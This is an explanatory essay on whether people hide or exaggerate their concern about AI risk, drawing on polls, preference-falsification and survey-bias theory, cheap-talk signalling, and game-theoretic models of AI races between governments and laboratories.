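# Do People Hide Their Concern about AI Risk? Incentives, Distorted Surveys and Ways to Find Out

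## What it means to hide concern about AI risk

Concern about AI risk is the worry that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, from job losses to human extinction. Evidence of how common or strong that worry is comes mostly from polls of the public, surveys of experts, and speeches and interviews by influential people. Polls report percentages, expert surveys usually report median probabilities, and speeches convey little more than tone. None of these directly measures private belief, which here means what a person thinks about AI risk, regardless of the consequences of saying it.

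People have reasons both to understate and to overstate their concern about AI risk. An official may worry that an alarmed speech will persuade a rival government to start a crash programme. An executive doesn't want customers to think a product could kill them, but may want investors to think it is enormously powerful, and talk of catastrophe helps give that impression. Campaigners may tone down their concern to get a hearing or exaggerate it to attract donations. Researchers who look only for hidden concern will therefore miss exaggerated concern.

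Polls on AI risk are hard to interpret even if every respondent is honest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly say they are concerned, call the risk moderate and decline to call it high. The samples also differ, so wording may not explain the whole 40-point spread, but researchers have to rule it out before they suspect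 respondents of hiding their views.

### Belief, answer, statement and conduct

A hypothetical research manager at an AI company privately believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill most people within twenty years. In an anonymous survey, she answers 10%, because the form also asks for her job title and department and she worries that these could identify her. At a conference, she calls the risks real but manageable. At work, she argues for delaying a launch, at some cost to her bonus. An observer could measure her concern by her survey answer, her public statement or her conduct, and would get a different result from each, even though her belief hasn't changed.

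Conduct, anonymous answers and private conversation are all imperfect evidence of what people believe about AI risk. Conduct demands more of a person than talk, but it is often ambiguous. Staying at an AI company is equally consistent with seeing no danger and with thinking the company would be worse without you. Anonymity removes much of the reason to lie, but also most of the reason to think hard about the question. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* that executives temper their phrasing for the press and express fear privately. But people may also tailor what they say to colleagues, since in some offices worried people get more respect than calm ones.

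### Concern about what?

The word "concern" covers several largely unrelated fears. People may fear human extinction or losing control of AI systems. They may also fear that someone will use a working system to harm others, that AI will take jobs, or that they will lose to a rival company or country.

Americans rate these risks very differently when pollsters ask about each one separately. In the ABC poll, as The Pulse of NH reported, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about double the share for extinction. In a Chapman University survey of American fears, discussed in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, while AI replacing humans at work ranked lower, though still in the top 25.

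Any claim that someone hides concern about AI needs to name the risk, because a person can be frank about one risk and silent about another. A minister might talk every week about falling behind a foreign competitor and never mention losing control of AI, though both worry him. Combining his worries into a single score of "concern" would be misleading, since the first is usually a reason to speed up AI development and the second a reason to slow it down.

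Fear of losing to a rival also drives a race, in which each side cuts safety or speeds up because it fears another will get there first. Suppose two companies could each spend six months testing a new model. If both do, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other launches first and takes the customers. So each cuts its testing to four months, notices that the other has done the same, and cuts again. This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely believe the model is dangerous. A company that wrongly thinks its rival is about to launch will hurry just as much. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing with each other while also trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies, which puts the same pressure on them from two sides. Such a race creates one of the more respectable motives for silence,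 since people who warn that a technology is dangerous also tell rivals that it is powerful.

### Concealment, exaggeration and their lookalikes

Concealment means deliberately stating less concern than one has, whether by denial, softer wording or silence, and exaggeration means deliberately stating more. Both definitions require intent, because people may say the same things for several reasons without meaning to misstate their concern.

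The most common reason people give no estimate of AI risk, when they aren't hiding one, is uncertainty. A researcher whose estimate moves between 2% and 30% depending on what she read that morning isn't hiding anything when she says "I don't know". If she has settled on 30% and says "I don't know" because it is safer, she is concealing her view, even though a transcript of the conversation would look the same.

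Some people have no opinion to hide. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) built a theory of survey misreporting that only works if each respondent has a true value that their answer could differ from. They note that this assumption fails when people hold no specific attitude, even if they would answer when asked. This seems to be a problem for questions about human extinction, which many respondents may be considering for the first time.

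Self-deception is harder to classify. An engineer who would have to quit if he thought AI risk through may never think it through. He isn't concealing anything, because he isn't aware of holding back a belief. His survey answer can still be inaccurate, and promising him anonymity won't correct it. Blair and colleagues group this kind of error with lying to others, on the grounds that a respondent can be his own audience.

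Finally, people change their minds. An executive who dismissed the danger in 2023 and warns of it in 2026 may have been hiding his fear then, may be overstating it now, or may have learned something in between. A rough way to tell all these cases apart is to ask whether the person would have given a different answer at that moment if nothing had depended on it. The uncertain researcher, the blank respondent, the self-deceiver and the honest convert would all have given the same answer.

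### Preference falsification

The best-known theory of hidden views comes from Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He uses the term "preference falsification" for cases where social pressure leads people to state views they do not hold. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" and a public preference as what the person actually conveys. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), he distinguishes preference falsification from staying silent, since people who falsify their preferences may argue for the side they privately oppose. He adds that they also misrepresent the information behind their preferences. This matters for AI because people often hide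 a belief about what will happen, and only secondarily a wish.

Kuran's standard example of people hiding their views is communist Eastern Europe. East Germans supported the regime almost unanimously in public before the Berlin Wall fell, but afterwards hardly anyone would admit to having supported it sincerely. A New York Times reporter who went to Prague to see how the Communists were getting on couldn't find any. People who had built careers in the party told him they had only been playing along, and some of them surely had been. But Kuran says it is difficult to tell sincere believers from falsifiers after a regime changes, because the pressure has reversed and the believers now have a reason to hide their past support. If alarm about AI ever becomes the respectable view, people will similarly claim they were worried all along, and it will be difficult to tell which of them were.

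Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives a numerical version of the theory, with positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A person wants the outcome to be 30 and would get some satisfaction from saying 30, but society would reward him most for saying 70. If he cares little about his reputation, he says 30. If he thinks his voice won't affect the outcome and he gets little from speaking truthfully, he says 70. Most people choose a number in between.

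What he says also depends on what everyone else is saying. Rasmusen's example is someone whose ideal is 20, who would publicly back 0 if the average stated opinion were 59 but 100 if it were 60. If enough people are near their thresholds, a few who switch can lead the rest to switch, and stated opinion changes sharply while private opinion barely moves. A sudden burst of warnings from AI researchers could therefore mean that they have become more worried about AI or more willing to say so, and counting the warnings won't show which.

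Rasmusen also objects that people in Kuran's theory falsify their preferences only in response to social reward and punishment. People also shade their views to influence a decision, and may exaggerate or conceal how extreme their position is, even when this hurts their reputation. An official who plays down AI risk to avoid starting a race is doing this. He may be under no social pressure, and might be more popular if he spoke up. So preference falsification describes only part of concealment, and evidence that nobody would be punished for voicing concern doesn't show that nobody is hiding it.

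Econlib cites interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. This is weak evidence of how common falsification is. The interviewers asked whether students had *ever* pretended, so one evasive seminar comment counts the same as four years of pretending. Students also might have wanted to please the interviewer.

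### Pluralistic ignorance

When enough people hide a view, others misjudge what the group thinks. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Student drinking is the textbook case. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes campuses where most students believe their peers are more comfortable with the local drinking habits than they are themselves.

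Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying. In a team of ten AI researchers, seven might be privately worried but never say so in meetings. Each of the seven hears no one else raise the concern and concludes that she is nearly alone, which gives her another reason to keep quiet. An anonymous survey would find that 70% of the team is worried. If it also asked each member to guess how many colleagues were worried, the guesses might average two or three out of ten. The gap between the two figures is the pluralistic ignorance, which a survey can't detect if it asks only whether people are worried themselves.

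### Sensitivity bias

Sensitivity bias is the survey error that arises when people misreport because a truthful answer could have bad consequences for them. Blair and colleagues prefer the term to the older "social desirability bias", which covers only the wish for approval and leaves out fines, lost jobs and violence. A mild example comes from early American election studies, where respondents overreported having voted by 10 to 15 percentage points.

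Survey bias is the share of people who would say yes in a survey minus the share for whom yes is true. A positive result means overreporting and a negative one means underreporting. If 60% of a population privately thinks AI extinction is a serious risk, a quarter of those people deny it when asked, and everyone else answers truthfully, the survey shows 45%, a bias of minus 15 points. If the population instead splits evenly and a fifth of each half gives the other half's answer, the survey shows 50% and the bias is zero, even though one answer in five is false. A poll can therefore get the total right when many people hide their concern and just as many exaggerate theirs.

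According to the theory, the bias affects a respondent only when four conditions all hold. The respondent has some person or group in mind while answering, thinks this audience could learn or infer the answer, has an idea of which answer it prefers, and expects to suffer in some way for not giving it. An employee answering a survey run by her own AI company may well meet all four. A stranger answering a web panel about AI at home probably doesn't meet the last, unless he would be disappointed in himself for his answer.

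The preferred answer can also differ between groups. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The percentages alone can't show whether the parties simply disagree or whether some worried Republicans understate their concern and some unworried Democrats exaggerate theirs. Those two errors would partly cancel in the national figure and widen the gap between the parties.

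Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a view without revealing who holds it, and found biases typically below 10 points. The biases were larger where candour is dangerous. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that across 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes, direct questions overstated that support by an average of 14.2 points. The collection stops at the end of 2017 and covers topics like prejudice, turnout and vote buying, so it offers only a starting guess for AI. Still, a claim that an anonymous public poll understates fear of AI by 30 points would need strong evidence.

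### An order of work

The first step in checking a doubtful measure of someone's concern is to ask who gains if he sounds calmer or more alarmed than he is. Without knowing this, a reader can't tell whether to look for understated or overstated concern. The next step is to compare what he tells different audiences about the same type of risk at the same time, because a senator who discusses jobs with voters and loss of control with colleagues hasn't contradicted himself.

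If the measure is a survey, the next things to check are its wording, sample and promise of anonymity, which will explain many apparent cases of hiding. If they don't, indirect questions can estimate how many people in a group hold a view they won't admit to, but can't show who those people are. For individuals, the remaining evidence is records and conduct, such as internal emails, spending, votes and resignations. This evidence is slow to get and easy to read too much into, but it is dated. If someone now claims to have been worried in 2023, a memo they wrote that year expressing worry is good evidence that they were.

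## Whether hiding concern would slow a race

Some people who fear an AI race think it is safest to say little about the danger. An official who warns that AI could escape human control also tells foreign governments how powerful AI could become. A government that had largely ignored AI may conclude that whoever controls such a system will dominate everyone else. If it starts its own programme and the first country speeds up in response, both will have less time for safety than if the official had kept quiet.

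This chain breaks if the rival already knew how powerful AI could be, doesn't believe the official, or finds the warning more frightening than tempting.

### Attention hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls the general problem an "attention hazard", the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to try, and finding the most effective one takes a lot of searching. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, they tell him where to look. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious such hazards are.

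In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he wrote, kept worrying aloud that people could make them from easily available materials. He may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Zawahiri and Atif started a programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which a journalist, Alan Cullison, found on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

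Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to invent this. But al-Qaeda was already interested in weapons of mass destruction. It had set up a committee on them in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the interest to a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Western warnings probably turned an existing ambition towards biological weapons, but they didn't give al-Qaeda the means to make them. Its first microbiologist failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease.

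*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the al-Qaeda case and an older one. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own.

Neither case transfers easily to AI. Lewis and colleagues point out that publicity matters most when the potential misusers are unsophisticated, because sophisticated ones, such as a major government with its own AI researchers, probably know already or will soon find out. Zawahiri also wanted to kill people in Washington, so details about how deadly anthrax would be made an attack more attractive to him. A government that lost control of an AI system would be among the victims, so learning how much harm it could do might put the government off.

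### How a warning changes a rival's decision

A small example with invented numbers shows when a warning would start a race. Suppose a rival government would gain 5 in expectation from racing if AI turns out to be decisive, meaning that the leader gets a lasting advantage over everyone else. Racing costs it 2. A disaster would cost it 100, and by racing it adds r to the chance of one. If q is the probability it puts on AI being decisive, it races when

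5q − 2 − 100r > 0

Before anyone warns it, the rival thinks q is 0.3 and doesn't consider disaster, so racing is worth −0.5 and it stays out. A warning raises its estimate of q to 0.8. Racing is now worth 2 before the rival accounts for the danger, so it races only if it thinks r is below 2%.

| What the rival believes | q | r | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has warned it | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | Stays out |
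| A warning persuades it mainly of AI's power | 0.8 | 1% | +1 | Races |
| A warning persuades it of power and danger | 0.8 | 3% | −1 | Stays out |
| Nobody has warned it, but it already believes in AI's power | 0.8 | 0 | +2 | Races |

The effect of a warning therefore depends on which belief it moves more. A ten-point rise in q makes racing more attractive by 0.5, and a half-point rise in r cancels that out. Warnings look fairly safe here only because the example treats a disaster as twenty times as bad as winning is good. If the rival lost 20 instead of 100 in a disaster, it would race at any r below 10%.

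Silence works only on the rival in the first row, who doesn't yet rate AI highly. It has no effect on the rival in the last row, who is already racing but would stop if given a believable warning of a 3% danger.

The example also depends on r being the chance of disaster that the rival *adds* by racing. Suppose the rival thinks the chance is 10% if only the other country races and 10.5% if both do. Then r is half a percent, racing is worth 1.5, and the rival's government races even if it is badly frightened. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger version of this point with a formal model of when rivals deploy AI. Because the catastrophe would hit all of them, the same risk term appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out of the condition that sets the timing, however large the catastrophe is. The result assumes symmetric payoffs, and I doubt it would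 hold if a country thought its own restraint made disaster much less likely.

### Knowing who is ahead

Information can also be dangerous in formal models of technology races, though there it is information about rivals' capability. In the first such model, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win safely itself, and at 1 it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

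*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for the safety levels two players choose when they know each other's capability. If enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The laggard won't go below 0.05, because winning with a 5% chance of avoiding disaster is worth no more to it than losing to a leader with a 25% chance. With a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and with a lead of 0.8 it takes no risk.

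Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other, because teams that discover they are nearly tied have the strongest reason to cut back on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this last result depends on the best performer always winning. In their model, luck also plays a part, and "decisiveness" measures how strongly performance affects who wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.5 gives a state about a 95% chance of winning, while at 1 the same lead gives it a 62% chance. They then compare races in which states don't know even their own capability, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which all capabilities are public.

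Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead settles the race. In the plotted case, the order reverses when decisiveness is about 6. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart know it and compete less, while states that are close cut safety to get in front. If decisiveness is high, the close contests are so dangerous that they outweigh the benefit of less competition elsewhere. If luck matters more, even closely matched states gain little by cutting safety, and they soon stop doing it. When capabilities are private, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is weak too, so it keeps cutting safety, and luck gives it more chances to win. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting safety would help.

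Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of concealment both with and without an arms race. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles, when it had 40 itself. By 1965 it had built over 1,000. Accurate public information might have prevented much of that build-up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without setting off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

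Both models deal with what players know about capability, not concern. All the players dislike disaster to the same degree and know this about each other, so nobody has a private fear to hide. The models therefore give no direct evidence on whether hiding concern makes a race safer or more dangerous.

Warnings that reveal capability can affect a race. A company that calls its new model too dangerous to release is telling competitors how far it has got. Those just behind may cut their testing to catch up, while those far behind may give up. An official has a better case for keeping such details quiet in a close race that a small lead would decide than in one where luck matters. But he could still say he was worried without revealing the details.

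### Shared fear as a reason for restraint

The case against silence is clearest in work that treats the race as a problem of trust. People who want the US to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that, if so, a rival might attack to stop the project, the winner might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of it might overpower their own country's institutions. The US and its rival should therefore both prefer that nobody builds it.

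If they are right, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a side that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, but their argument works only if these two values are swapped. With that correction, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

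Now suppose country A privately has these payoffs but, hoping to avoid a race, tells the world that the risks of AI are trivial. Country B may infer that A would gain 12 by racing alone, in which case A would race whatever B did. B would then put the chance that A holds back below one in nine, so B would race, and A, seeing this, would race too, though both would have preferred to stop. A's concealment would have caused the race by creating pluralistic ignorance between the governments.

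Fear on only one side doesn't stop a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, it builds. They quote Allan Krass, a writer on arms control, who thought verification could only support a "mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race", which governments can't have if they hide their concern from each other.

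However, the same paper contains a good argument for silence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state would have no motive to race if it didn't know what superintelligence could do for its military. Silence might keep such a state out of the race, at least until it noticed the data centres, which they think would be too large to hide.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much fear it takes to make a moratorium serve a country's own interest. Two states choose whether to pause or to race, and a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control. The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, their formulas give these thresholds:

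- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race, even if each expects the other to pause.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Concealment would do the most damage in the middle range. Two governments that both put the cost at 5 can pause if each knows how worried the other is, but both race if each thinks the other puts it at 1. This example goes beyond the paper, which treats the cost as an objective fact and leaves what each side believes about the other's beliefs to future work.

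When one state is ahead, two equally frightened states can still behave differently. With a capability lead of 0.2 and the other settings unchanged, a cost of 3 is enough to make the leader pause but not the laggard, who sees a chance to overtake. If the leader announces that it is frightened enough to stop, it may encourage the laggard.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. That would be an argument for silence, since a warning can convey such certainty. Doubling their setting for uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a state that puts the cost at 3 pauses whether or not it trusts its rival. With the lower uncertainty, it pauses only if it trusts its rival. But someone always wins in their formulas, and the setting changes only how much a lead counts. It is the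 inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so the result is better evidence about the effect of luck than about the effect of doubts over whether superintelligence can exist.

The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried is weaker than its model. That evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new institutes, and open letters and polls are the kind of evidence that concealment and exaggeration distort. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

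Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country changes its rival's perceived incentives by racing, and that the rival is substantially less likely to race if the country refrains. They admit that their payoff matrix leaves out this effect. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two papers aren't fully independent. The disagreement with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is over whether a government thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger. Fear can hold back a government that thinks so, but more fear won't help if the government thinks disaster is equally likely whether or not it holds back.

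### What a silent government still reveals

Governments and companies can hide fear much more easily than spending or ambition. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin as saying in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Neither remark establishes what the Russian or Chinese government intends, but it is hard to believe that the major powers still need a foreign safety warning to realize that AI matters.

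For such rivals, silence about risk is probably counterproductive. If a government says nothing about danger while its companies build enormous data centres, its rivals see the reasons to race but not its reasons to stop. In the earlier example, q goes up and r stays at zero. The effect may be worse if rivals discover that the government has been suppressing discussion, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who finds someone hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Silence makes more sense towards a small group or a state that has shown little interest in AI, particularly about methods that would help it do harm.

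An official who hides his fear of AI to avoid a race also makes it harder to find out whether the fear is justified, because the people best able to correct him do not hear about it. Lewis and colleagues describe an example from biology. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria that produce the toxin, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins.

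## When a warning, or a silence, can be believed

A government that hears a rival warn about AI has to decide whether the rival means it. If the warning works, the government slows down and the rival gets ahead, so even a rival who sees no danger has a reason to give the same warning. People have long suspected companies of this too. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the charge that public warnings are a way to win the technical race or increase sales. Elon Musk was the main target because he warned about AI while developing it.

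### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making and that nobody can check, but it can still be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who wants the same outcome as the listener can reveal everything he knows, while a speaker whose gain is always the listener's loss can convey nothing.

Most speakers fall somewhere in between. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who talks to a receiver, who then takes a decision that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

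Suppose an AI system's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to set caution equal to the danger, and her adviser, who knows the danger, wants it 0.1 higher. If she took his numbers at face value, he would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract it, and he would add more. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the danger is below or above 0.3. She then sets caution at the average of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he gains nothing by misreporting. He could credibly report which of five ranges the danger was in if he wanted caution only 0.02 higher than she did, but could not credibly report anything about the danger if he wanted it 0.25 higher or more.

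The direction of the bias also matters. When this adviser says the danger is low, the regulator learns that it is between 0 and 0.3, but when he says it is high, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. If an adviser wants 0.1 *less* caution than the regulator, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and his warnings become more precise than his reassurances. A warning therefore deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would rather the listener stayed calm.

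### One speaker, several audiences

Laboratories and governments usually address several audiences, and a message that reassures one can alarm another. A call to slow down may please regulators and voters, but a national security official may hear it as a proposal to lose the AI race. In September 2026, when AI companies were calling for restraint, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

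In 1989, the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons extended the theory of cheap talk to two audiences and showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less believable. Invented numbers can illustrate both effects.

Suppose a company knows whether its model is dangerous. It wants the regulator to think the model is safe, because new rules would cost it 3. It wants investors to think the model is dangerous, and therefore powerful. That belief is worth 5 if it is true but only 2 if it is false, because investors soon find out. In private, the company would always tell the regulator "safe" and investors "dangerous", so neither would believe it. In public, calling a dangerous model dangerous gains it 2 overall, and calling a safe model dangerous loses it 1, so the company tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

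Now suppose the company would gain 2 from rules if its model is dangerous, because they would bind competitors too, and would lose 2 from them if the model is safe. It would be honest with the regulator in private. But a public warning would also show rivals how far it has got, and they would speed up, so the company would lose 3. That is more than it could gain from the rules, so in public the company always says "safe" and the regulator learns nothing.

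In the first case, the company is honest only because everyone is listening, so its private statements are not more honest than its public ones. Private statements are more honest in the second case, which is what people who compare the two kinds of statement often assume.

When speakers can prove what they say, these results change but the problem remains. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline then disappears. A speaker may still reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. In that case he always does better in public, so he has no reason to offer private meetings.

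### How much a warning or a silence should change a belief

The value of a warning depends on how often people would give it if there were no danger. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 20 have seen a real danger and 80 have seen none, so the prior probability of danger is 0.2. If 90% of the first group and 5% of the second give a warning, there will be 18 true warnings and 4 false ones. A listener who hears a warning should then put the chance of danger at 18 in 22, or about 0.82.

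Suppose half of the laboratories that see no danger warn anyway, to slow a rival. There are then 40 false warnings, and the chance that a warning is true falls to 18 in 58, or about 0.31. A warning from a laboratory that does see danger now counts for far less, even though those laboratories behave exactly as before.

The same arithmetic applies to silence. If 90% of the laboratories that see a danger speak up, 2 of them stay silent, along with 76 of the others, so the chance that a silent laboratory has seen a danger is about 0.03. If half of those that see a danger hide it, 10 stay silent and the chance rises to about 0.12.

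| Share warning among those who see the danger | Share warning among those who don't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Exaggeration mainly makes warnings less informative, and concealment mainly makes silence less informative. If both are common enough, as in the last row, a listener learns nothing from a warning or from silence.

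Several warnings are better evidence than one only if the speakers are independent. Five independent warnings from laboratories that bluff half the time would raise belief to about 0.83, roughly as much as one warning from a laboratory that bluffs 5% of the time. But laboratories that read each other's statements and share a motive for bluffing are not independent, so a fifth warning from them may add almost nothing to the first.

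Silence is much more revealing when the speaker could have proved there was nothing to hide. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose every laboratory has run the same danger test and can either publish its true score or stay silent. The laboratories with the safest scores publish. The rest now look worse than average, so the safest of them publish too, and this continues until only those with the worst scores are silent. The argument fails if listeners don't know who has run the test, because they can't tell a laboratory hiding a terrible result from one that has no result.

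### Early warnings between rival laboratories

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger early, and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

The laboratories can fall into what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap", in which they demand so much evidence before acting that even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated safety work. For example, each might start the project at a danger reading of 40 if it had no competitor, but it waits for 80 because it fears losing its position. If both systems then read 60, both laboratories carry on, though each would have stopped alone. Each can also cite the other's inaction as a reason for its own.

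Sharing the evidence may not solve this, because the laboratory chooses what to share. If it ran 40 tests and 4 gave alarming results, it could send its rival only those 4. The rival knows this, and knows that the laboratory would benefit if the rival paused. According to the paper, selective disclosure that makes a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Rivals may then ignore even an honest laboratory whose 4 tests all gave alarming results.

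The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. In the Bayesian example, if half of the laboratories that see no danger bluff, but rivals can expose nine bluffs in ten, only 4 of the 40 false warnings survive, and belief in the danger after a warning returns to 0.82. Bluffing would also become less attractive.

A laboratory that is far ahead may find it hard to get a warning believed, because its competitors may have no model capable of the alarming behaviour and so can't reproduce the result. A competitor just behind could reproduce it, but could also benefit most from any technical details in the warning. Outside inspectors who can run the tests without passing on those details would help with both problems, if competitors trust them.

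*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each like to stop racing but aren't sure about the other. More advanced technology raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A rational firm will stop if it learns that its rival has stopped, but the rival may be the kind of firm that never stops. The first firm to stop therefore takes the risk that its rival will never follow, or will be slow to learn that it has stopped. If trust is low, the firms race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

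Better monitoring doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news reduces the loss from waiting to see whether the rival stops first, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, uses the model to argue for sharing information about AI development and verifying what companies share. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he is also an interested speaker whose statements listeners have to interpret.

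Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that both firms would slow down if their rivals did. The answers may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence, because the condition wasn't close to being met and an executive who would never stop could have said the same.

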